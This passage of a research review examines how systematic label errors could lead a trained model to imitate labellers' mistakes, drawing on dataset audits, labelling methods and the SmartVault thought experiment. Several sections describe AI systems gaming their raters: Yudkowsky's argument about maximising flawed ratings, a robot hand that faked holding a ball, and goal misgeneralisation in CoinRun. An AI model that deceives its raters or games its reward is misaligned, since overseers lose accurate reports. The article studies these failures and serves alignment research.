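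Half of the solutions were correct in both versions, so a model that merely reproduced the frequencies in its training data would give the correct solution half of the probability. To measure any preference for the truth beyond this, Krestnikov listed every wrong solution that the error generator could produce for a problem. He then calculated the correct solution's share of the total probability:

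share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + ΣP(wrong))

With random errors, the largest of the main models (86 million parameters) gave the correct solution a share of 59.0%, while smaller models did not favour it. With the single false rule, the models did not favour true mathematics over consistent false mathematics. The correct solution's share was between 43.5% and 48.8% at every size, and closer to 50% after adjusting for the wrong solutions being slightly shorter.

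The more usual test compares the correct solution with just one wrong one, and Krestnikov shows that this can exaggerate a model's preference for the correct solution. If an error can take ten forms, a model that reproduces the training frequencies gives 50% to the correct solution and 5% to each wrong one. The correct solution then wins every comparison, even though the model doesn't prefer it to errors as a whole. The 86-million-parameter model chose the correct solution over a random error 87.4% of the time on this test, which overstates its preference for the same reason. The effect also helped in Rolnick's experiment with digits, where random errors were divided among nine wrong answers.

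An earlier version of Krestnikov's paper relied on this test. It reported that accuracy rose from 47% to 79% when the wrong solutions followed two false rules instead of one, and treated this as evidence that unpredictable errors are harder for models to learn. He has withdrawn that interpretation because the correct solution's share of the total probability hardly changed.

A further experiment, on larger models (418 million to 3.08 billion parameters), kept the possible wrong solutions the same and varied only how wrong solutions were selected for the training text. When the selection was unpredictable, the correct solution's share was about 55%. When the selection followed a pattern the model could learn, that share dropped to about 43%, although the correct solution remained more probable than the particular wrong one in the text. This is close to a direct test of random versus systematic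 errors, and predictability made the errors more harmful.

The one exception was a false rule that added a fixed number to the first multiplication in a problem and left the rest of the working correct. With this rule, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 55.6% of the time. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this, but the result suggests that models learn some predictable errors less readily than others. His models are tiny by current standards, and they were trained on contradictory text rather than fine-tuned on human labels.

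### Would a perfect student learn to fool its teacher?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for arguing that advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction, says that people who rate an AI system's behaviour make systematic mistakes, which he calls "regular, compactly describable, predictable". The best explanation of their ratings therefore includes the mistakes. He concludes that a system which learned to predict the ratings perfectly, and then maximised them perfectly, would kill the people giving them.

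If mistakes in the ratings are predictable, the ideal predictor will include them. This follows mathematically from the same derivation as before, with ratings in place of answers. How closely a trained network approaches this ideal predictor is an empirical question.

The last step also requires a system that searches for highly rated outcomes, as the SmartVault's planner does. If people misjudge one plan in a thousand, a model that predicts their judgements is still accurate on average, but a planner looking for the highest rating may choose exactly the plans that people misjudge. Whether the result would be fatal depends on how powerful the system is and what else constrains it, so a theorem about cross-entropy can't settle the question.

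In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, two invented characters, the optimist Simplicia and the pessimist Doomimir, disagree about how much harm mistaken labels do. Simplicia points out that a network can learn to read digits even when its training data has twenty noisy labels for every correct one. She asks why biased human ratings should lead to death rather than a small loss of performance. Doomimir thinks that raters' mistakes push training towards a system that models how it gets rewarded.

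The dialogue ends with Simplicia's question unanswered. In the comments, a reader offered Yudkowsky's argument as the standard reply, and the dialogue's author admitted not yet understanding it properly. The two continued the debate partly in character, with the author writing Simplicia's lines and the reader writing Doomimir's. The reader warned that Doomimir's lines were not always the reader's own opinions.

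The pessimists replied that the correct label in the digits experiment had always been the most common, or at worst tied. Yudkowsky's concern includes questions that most people get wrong. Another commenter objected that labelling many 1s as 7s is also a regular, easily described mistake, yet it did little damage. The mathematics supports the pessimists here, because a regular mistake changes the most probable answer only when it becomes more common than the truth. The experiment therefore provides little reassurance about questions that most people get wrong, but it also does not show that a network trained on such mistakes would become dangerous.

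The optimists also observed that accuracy fell somewhat even when the correct label was clearly the most common. If the network had learned the label frequencies perfectly and always chosen the most common label, accuracy should not have changed. Limited data may explain the decline, but whatever the cause, training did not reach the theoretical minimum of the loss.

Simplicia also argues that a language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, and that training on human ratings then adjusts it only slightly. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model. On this view, the model answers using human concepts, and the later training does little to make it start calculating how to please a rater.

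Doomimir cited a robot hand that researchers had trained on human judgements in 2017. It learned to hover between the camera and a ball so it appeared to hold the ball. Simplicia replied that this system had learned by trial and error, without pretraining. Doomimir countered that pretraining makes people's mistakes easier to predict, because human writing is full of information about what people believe and how others mislead them. The penalty does not clearly prevent a model from misleading people, because it discourages text that is very improbable under the pretrained model, and misleading text is common on the internet.

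Both arguments about pretraining are plausible, since a pretrained model already represents much of what it would need for either policy. Neither side measured which policy pretraining helps more. The cross-entropy formula cannot be used to work this out, because it describes only the lowest possible loss and not how the model changes during training.

The order in which a model learns the task and the labelling errors may matter a great deal. Liu and colleagues reported in 2020 that networks learn the clean patterns in a dataset before they memorise the wrong labels, so a developer can avoid some of the damage by stopping training early. This works for random errors because the network has to memorise them one by one. A systematic error is a pattern too, and a model might learn it as early as the correct ones. One commenter expected that careful early stopping would still keep performance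 from getting worse as models grow, but that performance would eventually level off. That prediction depends on how quickly models learn the task compared with how quickly they learn the labellers' mistakes.

The two sides also disagreed about what would count as evidence. Simplicia cited a 2020 experiment in which human raters preferred a model's summaries when training had changed the pretrained model slightly, but not when it had changed the model more. Doomimir objected that the experiment measured success by the raters' own judgement, so it could not reveal mistakes that all the raters would make. To reveal such mistakes, an experiment needs a more reliable source of answers than the one used in training. Chong and colleagues had one in their experts' labels, without which their model's declining accuracy would have looked like an improvement.

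## How accurate must the labels be, and can people reach that accuracy?

In the earlier example, an inductive bias of 9,000 bits towards the intended policy could withstand about 1,360 systematic errors. Whether a dataset stays within such a limit depends on its size as well as its error rate.

### The margin of error

In an appendix called "Avoiding data errors", Christiano and colleagues reasoned that if training leads to the intended policy when every label is correct, it will also do so when a small enough share of the labels is wrong. They called this tolerance the margin of error. If 10,000 examples are enough to learn the intended policy, any error rate well below 1 in 10,000 is tolerable, because the dataset will probably contain no errors. If the developer needs a billion examples, the rate has to be about 1 in a billion.

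Under this rule, the error rate must be well below 1 in 10,000 for a dataset of 10,000 examples. At exactly 1 in 10,000, the dataset has only a 37% chance of being free of errors, compared with 99% at 1 in a million.

The rule is strict because it assumes that a single systematic error could be too many. More generally, if the bias withstands k systematic errors and the developer needs n examples, the tolerable rate of systematic errors is about k/n.

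| Examples needed | Tolerable rate if the bias withstands one error | Tolerable rate if it withstands 1,360 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 7 |
| 1 million | 1 in a million | 1 in 735 |
| 1 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 in 735,000 |

The figure of 1,360 comes from an invented bias, and nobody knows how large the real one is.

A developer could widen the margin by learning from fewer examples, but Christiano and colleagues warn that some ways to do this might favour imitation. For example, letting the reporter share parameters with the predictor could speed up learning but also give the reporter easy access to the predictor's model of people. They expect the reporter to need a lot of data anyway, because the hardest cases are those where the intended policy is complicated.

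They still considered data errors more tractable than inductive bias. The naive training strategy can fail even with perfect labels, so the training procedure has to change anyway. Until it does, nobody can say what data it will need or how large its margin will be. They also saw many promising ways to remove or tolerate errors, but thought inductive bias might be a fundamental obstacle. Once training favours the intended policy, only a tiny fraction of the data supports imitation, and they could easily imagine ordinary progress in machine learning dealing with that. Yudkowsky is more worried about the data, at least for very powerful systems.

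### Error rates in real datasets

Christiano and colleagues thought "realistic levels of care and paranoia" might achieve an error rate of 1 in a billion, although taking that much care over every example could cost too much. Audits of widely used datasets have found far higher error rates.

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined ten collections of images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged labels that looked improbable, and five crowd workers checked each flagged example, or a sample of them in the two largest collections. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it. On average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, ranging from 0.15% for the handwritten digits of MNIST to 10.12% for the sketches of QuickDraw. These are minimum figures because nobody checked the labels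 that the algorithm had not flagged. Even the MNIST rate is fifteen times as high as 1 error in 10,000.

The errors were mainly systematic. On the mislabelled images, larger networks matched the original wrong labels more often than smaller networks did, and the corrected labels less often. A developer who had only the original labels would have preferred the larger networks.

Later audits have not found language datasets to be more accurate. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts recheck 5,700 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a popular test covering 57 subjects. They estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain errors. In virology the figure was 57%. Many of the wrong answers there were to fairly simple questions, which suggests that software miscopied them from a textbook.

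Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, studied four datasets in which people had judged whether a text was consistent with a source. They had several language models relabel 160 examples from each, and two experts re-examined every example on which the models disagreed with the original label. Between 6.2% and 21.2% of the labels were wrong, depending on the dataset. The experts never saw examples on which the models made the same mistake as the original labeller, so the true rates may be higher. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) reports the lowest rate among the recent audits. It compares 301,353 word labels from a much-studied collection of news text with a corrected version and finds that 1.20% differ.

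Questions written by experts can be worse. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions for testing leading AI systems. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) passed only 668 of them unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. Some of the revised questions had a correct answer and only a faulty explanation, so the share of wrong answers is smaller than these numbers suggest. Still, the corrections raised leading models' scores by about 7 to 10 percentage points. People's labels seem least reliable near the limits of human expertise, where a developer would most like to have more of them.

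These audits do not prove that people can't reach the necessary accuracy. They count random errors along with systematic ones, and most of the datasets were built with much less care than Christiano and colleagues had in mind. A developer can also choose easy questions and discard doubtful ones. But going from an error rate of 1% to 1 in 10,000 means eliminating 99 of every 100 errors, and reaching 1 in a billion means reducing the rate by a further factor of 100,000.

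It is also hard to confirm that an error rate is very low. *VeRA* (2026) describes a way to generate new versions of competition mathematics problems, with a program to compute each answer. Experts checked 209 of these and found no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n independent checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so finding none in 209 checks gives 95% confidence only that the rate is below 1.4%. The bound rises to 2.0% if errors occur together in problems that share an answer program.

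By the same formula, showing that an error rate is below 1 in 10,000 requires checking about 30,000 examples and finding no errors, which is three times as many examples as the dataset would contain. The checkers must also be more reliable than the labels, but Northcutt and colleagues found corrections that were wrong even though all five reviewers had agreed on them.

Many audits examine only suspicious examples, which finds errors with less work but doesn't measure how common they are. For example, *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected test of questions about long documents, took its corrections from questions that an AI system answered confidently but got no marks for. It reports that the overall error rate is still unmeasured.

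### Where label errors come from

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat a label as a measurement, much as survey researchers treat an answer to a questionnaire. Their basic model is:

probability of a correct label = Φ(μ + β + ρ + σ)

Φ is a function that converts any number into a probability, μ is the true answer, and β is the difficulty of the question. For example, the sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" could mislead anyone about what is talking. ρ is the labeller's lasting tendencies, so someone without medical knowledge may reject the same true claim about vitamin D every time. σ is passing circumstances such as tiredness, which may lead a person to deny something they affirmed earlier.

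Momentary lapses produce nearly random errors, while questions that mislead almost everyone produce systematic ones. A labeller's lasting tendencies may also produce systematic errors if the model can identify who wrote the label, or if all the labellers share the same gap in knowledge.

Chew and colleagues tested the model on 500 pairs of sentences. Four people had judged whether the first sentence in each pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and had explained their answers. Two months later, the same people reviewed one another's labels and their own. Difficulty, lasting tendencies and passing circumstances all contributed to the errors. Ambiguity had by far the largest measured effect, multiplying the odds of disagreeing with the consensus by about nine. For a typical labeller, that raises the error rate from roughly 6% to 35%.

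The ninefold figure is somewhat circular, because the researchers identified the ambiguous pairs partly from the labels. It also comes from one task with four labellers. If the pattern holds elsewhere, a developer could avoid many errors by leaving out ambiguous questions. Finding those questions would take some judgement, though, because simple features such as sentence length and shared vocabulary predicted almost nothing.

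### When disagreement is not a mistake

The error rate is well defined only if each question has a correct answer. Chew and colleagues extend their model to let labellers interpret the same question differently. They then count a label as an error only if the person who gave it later rejects it. By this standard, ambiguous pairs had fewer errors than clear ones, and most of the variation came from differences between labellers. They conclude that much of the disagreement in this task reflects stable differences in how people interpret the questions, but acknowledge that people may also agree because they use the same misleading shortcut.

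*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on data labelling and objects to the common practice of treating disagreement as noise. It cites research showing that people are more likely to flag hate speech when it targets their own racial group, and that men's judgements of street safety miss risks that women experience. A majority vote discards such differences. The paper also argues that poorly paid workers often guess which answer the client wants and give that one, because they fear losing pay.

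For a question such as whether a remark is offensive, the developer may want to know the distribution of people's opinions, and a model that predicts it has not failed. This objection has less force when the question has a factual answer, such as whether a diamond is in a room. Many of the errors found in the audits are also plain mistakes. *SALUS* (2026) reports that two doctoral students found 166 errors in a benchmark that pairs questions with database queries meant to answer them. Of these, 134 were queries that did not answer the question correctly, and only 14 were ambiguous questions.

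Among the exam questions that did not pass unchanged, Zhai and colleagues judged 37% of the mathematics answers definitely wrong, but in engineering and the humanities they could not decide whether most of the answers were right. A developer who wants very accurate labels would do better to start with subjects like mathematics, but those subjects may not cover the questions that matter for safety.

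### Penalising only clear mistakes

An ordinary loss penalises any departure from the label, including a harmless difference in wording. This rewards the imitating policy for copying people's arbitrary habits. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the developer instead generate an alternative to each of the model's answers and ask a person to compare the two. The loss is 1 if the model's answer is unambiguously worse, and 0 otherwise. If people judge well enough, an honest answer should never be penalised.

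The method has trouble with probabilities. Suppose the reporter says there is a 10% chance that the diamond will stay in the room, and it stays. A person can't be sure that 90% would have been a better answer, because unlikely things sometimes happen. Christiano and colleagues think the developer can avoid this problem by drawing many possible outcomes from the predictor and estimating the probability from those.

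A more serious weakness of the forgiving loss is that it doesn't protect against confident mistakes. A labeller fooled by a hacked camera will consider "the diamond is gone" clearly worse than "the diamond is safe", so the forgiving loss will penalise the intended policy just as the ordinary loss would.

### Asking an AI system for caveats

To prevent confident mistakes, Christiano and colleagues suggested training an AI critic to point out ways in which a person's judgement might be wrong. The person can then decline to judge, even often, as long as enough cases remain in which the person is still confident after hearing the caveats. The researchers did not think it extraordinary for people to be wrong in only one such case in a billion. They also expected that pointing out possible errors would be fairly easy for a system that can predict events and human judgements, since it must understand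 clearly how people reach their conclusions.

The developer still has to get the critic to report the problems it detects, which is a version of the original problem. If people reward the caveats they find convincing, training may produce a critic that is good at convincing them. Munir and colleagues describe a related difficulty in which people who check a machine's suggestions tend to confirm plausible ones instead of doing the work needed to disagree. A labeller might similarly take a lack of criticism as proof that nothing is wrong.

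Abstaining also changes which questions remain in the dataset. If people decline to judge every scene in which the camera might have been hacked, the training data will contain fewer of the scenes that could distinguish between the two policies.

### Rechecking influential examples

If a few wrong labels can turn the intended policy into the imitating one, those labels must have an unusually large effect on the model. Christiano and colleagues propose looking for them with influence functions, which use the gradient of the loss to estimate how much each training example affects the model's answer to a given question. The developer would apply these to questions on which the intended and imitating policies disagree, then carefully relabel the most influential examples or discard them. Only a small part of the data would then need careful checking.

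The method is less promising when many examples contain the same mistake, because no single one of them has much influence. Surprising labels may also be correct. *RLTHF* (2025), which describes a method for directing human effort to the most useful comparisons between responses, found that wrong labels in existing preference data were mixed with examples that were hard to judge. Discarding both kinds could remove the most informative examples. In the audit by Northcutt and colleagues, only 51% of the flagged labels were wrong, so discarding all of them would have removed almost as many correct labels as wrong ones.

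A developer can also use other AI systems to find labels that look wrong. When the group of models used by Nahum and colleagues was more than 95% confident that a label was wrong, experts agreed over two-thirds of the time. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) uses language models to choose which translations from English into formal logic people should recheck first. This saves effort because the models rarely flag a correct translation, but the paper recommends testing that assumption on a small sample before relying on it with new data or a new model. Neither approach will catch mistakes that the models share with the labellers.

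### Weighting labellers by expertise

Some labellers are much more reliable than others, and a developer may be able to work out which ones without knowing any correct answers. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, give each labeller an expertise score β between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the β for difficulty above). With K possible answers, they assume that

probability of a label = β × the model's probability for it + (1 − β)/K

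A labeller with a score of 1 gives labels that follow the model's probabilities, while one with a score of 0 guesses at random. Training adjusts the scores and the model together. If a labeller's answers fit poorly with what the model has learned from everyone else, their score falls and their labels have less influence.

Ghiasvand and colleagues tried this method on three datasets whose real labellers varied widely in reliability. It gave the best results in all 12 comparisons, beating the strongest alternative by 2.9 percentage points on average. On one dataset, where models learned to recognise personal attacks in Wikipedia discussions from a single label per comment, accuracy rose from 84.7% to 92.4%. With simulated labellers, the method beat ordinary fine-tuning in 152 of 162 tests, by an average of 5.0 points.

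The researchers chose the most and least reliable labellers from each real dataset, which favours a method that exploits such differences. On a fourth dataset, labelled by trained people whose work was of similar quality, the method brought essentially no gain. On a task with only two possible answers, accuracy still improved, but the scores were poor estimates of how reliable the labellers were. A labeller who was right 90% of the time received a score of 0.28. The largest model had 780 million parameters, so it is unclear how much the method would help a current model.

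For the choice between the intended and imitating policies, the method's main weakness is that it judges labellers by how well their labels fit a model trained on everyone's labels. If nine labellers in ten mistake a glass copy for the diamond, the one who notices the difference may look unreliable. The method did cope with some shared errors in simulation. In one set of tests, two out of three labellers were wrong 90% of the time and tended to choose the same wrong answer, yet the method beat ordinary fine-tuning by an average of 7.0 to 19.4 points, depending on the size of the model. But those labellers made mistakes on questions of every kind. The method gives each labeller a single score for all the questions in a task, so it cannot allow for people who are usually reliable but all misjudge glass copies.

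Christiano and colleagues would use differences between labellers in almost the opposite way. In practice, they would train several reporters on data from different people, including a small amount produced with extreme care, and treat a plan as dangerous if any reporter reports tampering. One good reporter would then be enough to flag a dangerous plan. They note that this stops working if training rewards any reporter for giving alarming answers.

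## Does collecting more labels help?

Collecting more labels helps random errors cancel out, as they tend to do in larger datasets, and makes the data more likely to include kinds of question that a smaller dataset missed. But it doesn't correct mistakes that most labellers share. And if people label every new question correctly, the intended and imitating policies still fit the data equally well.

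A larger dataset can be worse if nobody corrects the mistakes, because systematic errors accumulate while the inductive bias stays fixed. Christiano pointed out in 2021 that a developer who collects labels indefinitely, and neither fixes nor ignores the occasional errors, will end up with the imitating policy however good the inductive bias is. For an idealised learner, doubling the bias only doubles the number of examples needed to produce the imitating policy. Real training uses a finite dataset, though, and nobody knows whether it is large enough for this to happen.

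### More opinions on the same question

A developer can also spend extra labels on questions that already have one, by asking several people and averaging their answers. How much this helps depends on how often they go wrong together. Suppose each of n labellers has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two labellers have correlation ρ. The variance of the average adds up n variances and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², then divides by n²:

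variance of the average = (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For independent labellers it would be σ²/n, so the panel is worth only

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent labellers. As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.25, even a million labellers are worth no more than four independent ones.

Several recent measurements of ρ come from panels of AI judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent ones, and errors overlapped more between judges from the same family of models than between judges from different families. *RoPoLL* (2026) derives the same limit of 1/ρ and finds that adding judges beyond about three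 helps little. Human labellers' errors may overlap more or less than those of AI judges.

The effective number measures only how much the average varies, not whether the average is centred on the truth. Even a large panel of independent labellers will almost certainly be wrong about a glass copy that fools most people.

### What is a cheap label worth?

Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, ask a similar question about labels for new examples. They call an expert's label "gold" and a label from a cheaper, less reliable source "weak". If the weak labels' errors are independent, a dataset with n_g gold labels and n_w weak ones is worth

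effective size = n_g + λ n_w

gold labels. The exchange rate λ is the share of a gold label's information that a weak label carries. For a yes-or-no question on which both answers are equally common, and a weak labeller who errs at rate η,

λ = 1 + η log₂ η + (1 − η) log₂ (1 − η)

A weak label is therefore worth 0.53 of a gold one if the error rate is 10%, 0.16 if it is 27.2%, and nothing if it is 50%. More weak labels always help as long as λ is above zero.

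With systematic errors, the model's expected error has an extra term:

error = A / (n_g + λ n_w)^b + D / (1 + c n_g)^d + E

The letters other than n and λ are constants. Weak and gold labels both reduce the first term, but only gold labels reduce the second, which comes from the weak labeller's systematic errors. E is what would remain with unlimited gold labels.

Xu and colleagues tested this on three collections of medical images. Their weak labeller was BiomedCLIP, an AI model trained on captioned figures from biomedical articles. When asked whether small patches of lymph-node tissue contained cancer, BiomedCLIP mislabelled 27.2% of them. For comparison, the researchers also reversed 27.2% of the true labels at random. The image classifiers they trained had these AUROC scores (guessing gives 0.5).

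| Gold labels | Gold only | With 50,000 BiomedCLIP labels | With 50,000 randomly corrupted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.846 | 0.946 |
| 50 | 0.832 | 0.846 | 0.940 |
| 100 | 0.868 | 0.851 | 0.958 |
| 1,000 | 0.936 | 0.857 | 0.958 |

Adding BiomedCLIP's labels greatly improved a classifier trained on ten gold labels, but made it worse once there were 100. BiomedCLIP itself scored about 0.84, and its labels kept the classifiers close to that score. With 5,000 gold labels, adding 1,000 BiomedCLIP labels lowered the score from 0.970 to 0.954, and adding 50,000 lowered it to 0.874. Larger classifiers had the same limit. Across six networks with 8 million to 89 million parameters, the best scores with few gold labels ranged only from 0.841 to 0.865.

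The randomly corrupted labels helped in every row, but less than the theory predicts. According to the formula, 50,000 of them should be as useful as about 7,800 gold labels, but the scores were between those for 1,000 and 5,000 gold labels.

Weak labels stopped helping once there were between 20 and 50 gold labels for photographs of skin lesions, and between 250 and 500 for chest X-rays. On the X-rays, BiomedCLIP's labels were better than randomly corrupted ones with the same error rate, by about 0.03 to 0.04. Most of the conditions are rare, so reversing 28% of the labels at random creates far more false cases than there are real ones. Systematic errors can therefore do less damage than random ones if they preserve some of the pattern.

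The formula with the extra term fits the results better than the simpler one, but it has more constants to adjust. For the skin lesions, the best fit gave λ values of 1.46 and 3.84. Taken literally, these values mean that a weak label is worth more than a gold one, which is impossible under the theory. The classifiers were also small, and most had been pretrained only on ordinary photographs, so they had little medical knowledge to offset a wrong label.

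Xu and colleagues recommend adding weak labels only when a model trained on gold labels alone does worse than the weak labeller's ceiling. This rule was correct in 39 of 42 settings. Applying it requires gold labels to score both the model and the weak labeller, and developers have none for questions that people always get wrong.

### Many cheap labels or a few good ones?

A language model may already hold the answers to the questions it is learning to classify. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied how to spend a fixed labelling budget in that situation. They set hypothetical prices of $1 for a correct label and $0.10 for a cheap one from a small language model. They fine-tuned a larger model, Llama-3 8B, on cheap labels and then on correct ones, varying how much of the budget went to each.

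| Budget | Cheap labels in the best mix | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

A small budget buys too few correct labels to train on, while cheap labels at least push the model in roughly the right direction. Once the model has learned most of what it can from cheap labels, more money is better spent on correct ones. If the budget covers enough correct labels to train on, it is best to buy only those.

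Placing two worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy by up to 5 points while using almost no extra resources. Larger models needed fewer labels. On a yes-or-no version of the MMLU exam questions, GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy after training on ten examples, the fewest that OpenAI's service accepted, although its earlier training may have made the task unusually easy.

Mallen and Belrose did not study accuracy above 99% because their test sets were not reliable enough to measure it. They thought correct labels might matter more at that level, because unusual cases would need settling, or less, if the model already represents the task clearly. The margin of error that Christiano and colleagues discuss is far beyond the range they tested.

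*Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models under Calibrated Label Errors* (2026) estimates that, for one collection of images of the Earth's surface, clean labels are the better buy if they cost less than about three times as much as noisy ones. This break-even ratio ranged from 2.3 to more than 4 depending on the model.

Labels can also be cheap because they come from a slightly different task. *How Many Labels Does a Language Need?* (2026) covers text classification in African languages. Adding labelled news articles from other languages helped a simple model when it had 25 to 100 labels in the target language, but reduced its accuracy once it had more than a few hundred.

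These studies measure average accuracy. Which questions get the good labels may matter more for whether a model learns the intended policy or one that imitates labellers. Christiano suggested in 2021 that a developer could use two labelling processes, an ordinary one and a much more thorough one, and include some questions where the thorough process reveals a mistake by the ordinary one. A policy that predicts ordinary labellers would then fit the data worse than the intended policy. The model could still learn to predict the thorough process instead. Christiano argued that it would not, but his argument relied on several assumptions that he thought could easily fail.

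### Are a thousand good examples enough?

Early work on chatbots suggested that fine-tuning needs surprisingly little human data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts and ranked the model's answers to 33,000. OpenAI used a further 31,000 prompts, without human labels, for reinforcement learning. The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

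The contractors agreed with one another 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues trained models to predict some contractors' rankings, then tested them on other contractors. Accuracy was 72.4% for the contractors used in training and only slightly lower, 69.6%, for the others, which suggests that the models had mostly learned preferences the contractors shared. Hiring more people like them would probably not have corrected any mistakes they shared.

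Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they could not measure honesty because that requires comparing the model's answers with its beliefs, which they could not observe, so they measured truthfulness instead. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. People rated its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of comparisons. In tests on a smaller model, using up to 16 times as many examples from the same source did not improve the results, but using more varied prompts and better answers did. Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly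 teaches it which style and format to use.

Their evidence consisted mostly of ratings by people or by other AI models. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) instead checked answers against a key. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of new problems and the mathematics copy solved 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o preferred the LIMA copy's answers in 84.4% of comparisons and the mathematics copy's in 0.24%, so a developer who relied on those preferences would have chosen the less accurate model.

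Raghavendra and colleagues also found that formatting mistakes nearly disappeared after 100 examples, while accuracy kept rising roughly as a power of the number of examples. A thousand examples may therefore be more than enough to teach a model the style of the answers, but it may need far more to learn the skill.

Both views are still found in practice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) teaches a "LIMA principle", and a survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), finds that fewer than 1,000 curated examples are often enough to bring out a model's ability to reason. But the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose first phase of fine-tuning used about 2.9 million examples.

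The number of labels needed seems to depend on how much of the task the model can already do. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure this by the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score using the model. The program can contain training examples, changes to the model's parameters or a prompt. For some tasks in mathematics, translation and following instructions, programs of 151 kilobytes or less gave strong results. Such a program adds very little to what the model learned in pretraining. But the scores measure skill on tasks that people can mark. The intended and imitating policies may do equally well on these tasks, so a short program could be using either.

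In other recent tests of skill, the number of examples at which gains level off varies widely. In *SFT-TA* (2025), a study of finding themes in text, gains were small after about 300 examples, and further data mainly made repeated training runs more alike. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), scores were still rising at 9,625 examples.

More data can also make a model worse at kinds of task the training set doesn't cover, and a developer who tests only familiar tasks will miss the decline. In *PhysFieldBench* (2026), which tests models on questions about physical fields, doubling the training data from 2,250 to 4,500 examples raised the score on the kinds of task it covered from 52.6 to 58.2, but lowered the score on other kinds from 25.8 to 16.2. *EvoLM* (2025) reports a similar pattern with 50,000 to 400,000 examples. Its models kept improving on familiar tasks but sometimes got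 worse on unfamiliar ones.

Few of these experiments try to measure honesty. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) do so in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, where they define honesty as confidence that matches how often the model is right. They first trained a model to predict how consistently it would answer each question if asked repeatedly, which can be done without knowing the correct answers. They then trained it on 1,000 labels showing whether its answers were correct. Its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.844, compared with 0.862 for a model trained on more than 560,000 such labels and 0.734 for one trained on the 1,000 labels alone.

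This suggests that a small number of labels can be enough when the model already has a usable signal of its own uncertainty and the labels only have to adjust that signal. But the correct answers all came from existing datasets, so the experiment could not distinguish confidence that an answer is true from confidence that it matches the answer key.

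## What kind of variety in the training data helps?

A dataset could show the SmartVault with thousands of different thieves, rooms and lighting conditions but no hacked cameras. This variety may help a model cope with new rooms, but the labellers would understand every scene, so it would favour neither the intended policy nor the imitating one.

To favour the intended policy, the dataset needs correctly labelled questions that an ordinary labeller would get wrong. Each one counts against imitation just as a systematic error counts against the intended policy. For the idealised learner in the earlier example, about 1,360 such questions would outweigh an inductive bias of 9,000 bits towards imitation.

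These questions also need to fool people in different ways. A thousand scenes with the same glass copy might only teach the model to imitate people except on glass copies. If each exception takes 100 bits to describe, imitation with exceptions stays the shorter policy until the dataset covers about 90 kinds of mistake.

### The coin at the end of the level

Researchers first tested this kind of variety in video games, where the computer can score play correctly. In CoinRun, a character starts at the left end of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play it by trial and error. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. It practised on 100,000 automatically generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end.

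The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged enemies competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Running to the end had earned the full reward in training, so training on 100,000 different layouts had not taught the agent to look for the coin.

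The agent went for the coin far more reliably when 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the smallest share tested above zero, than when none did. Larger shares helped further.

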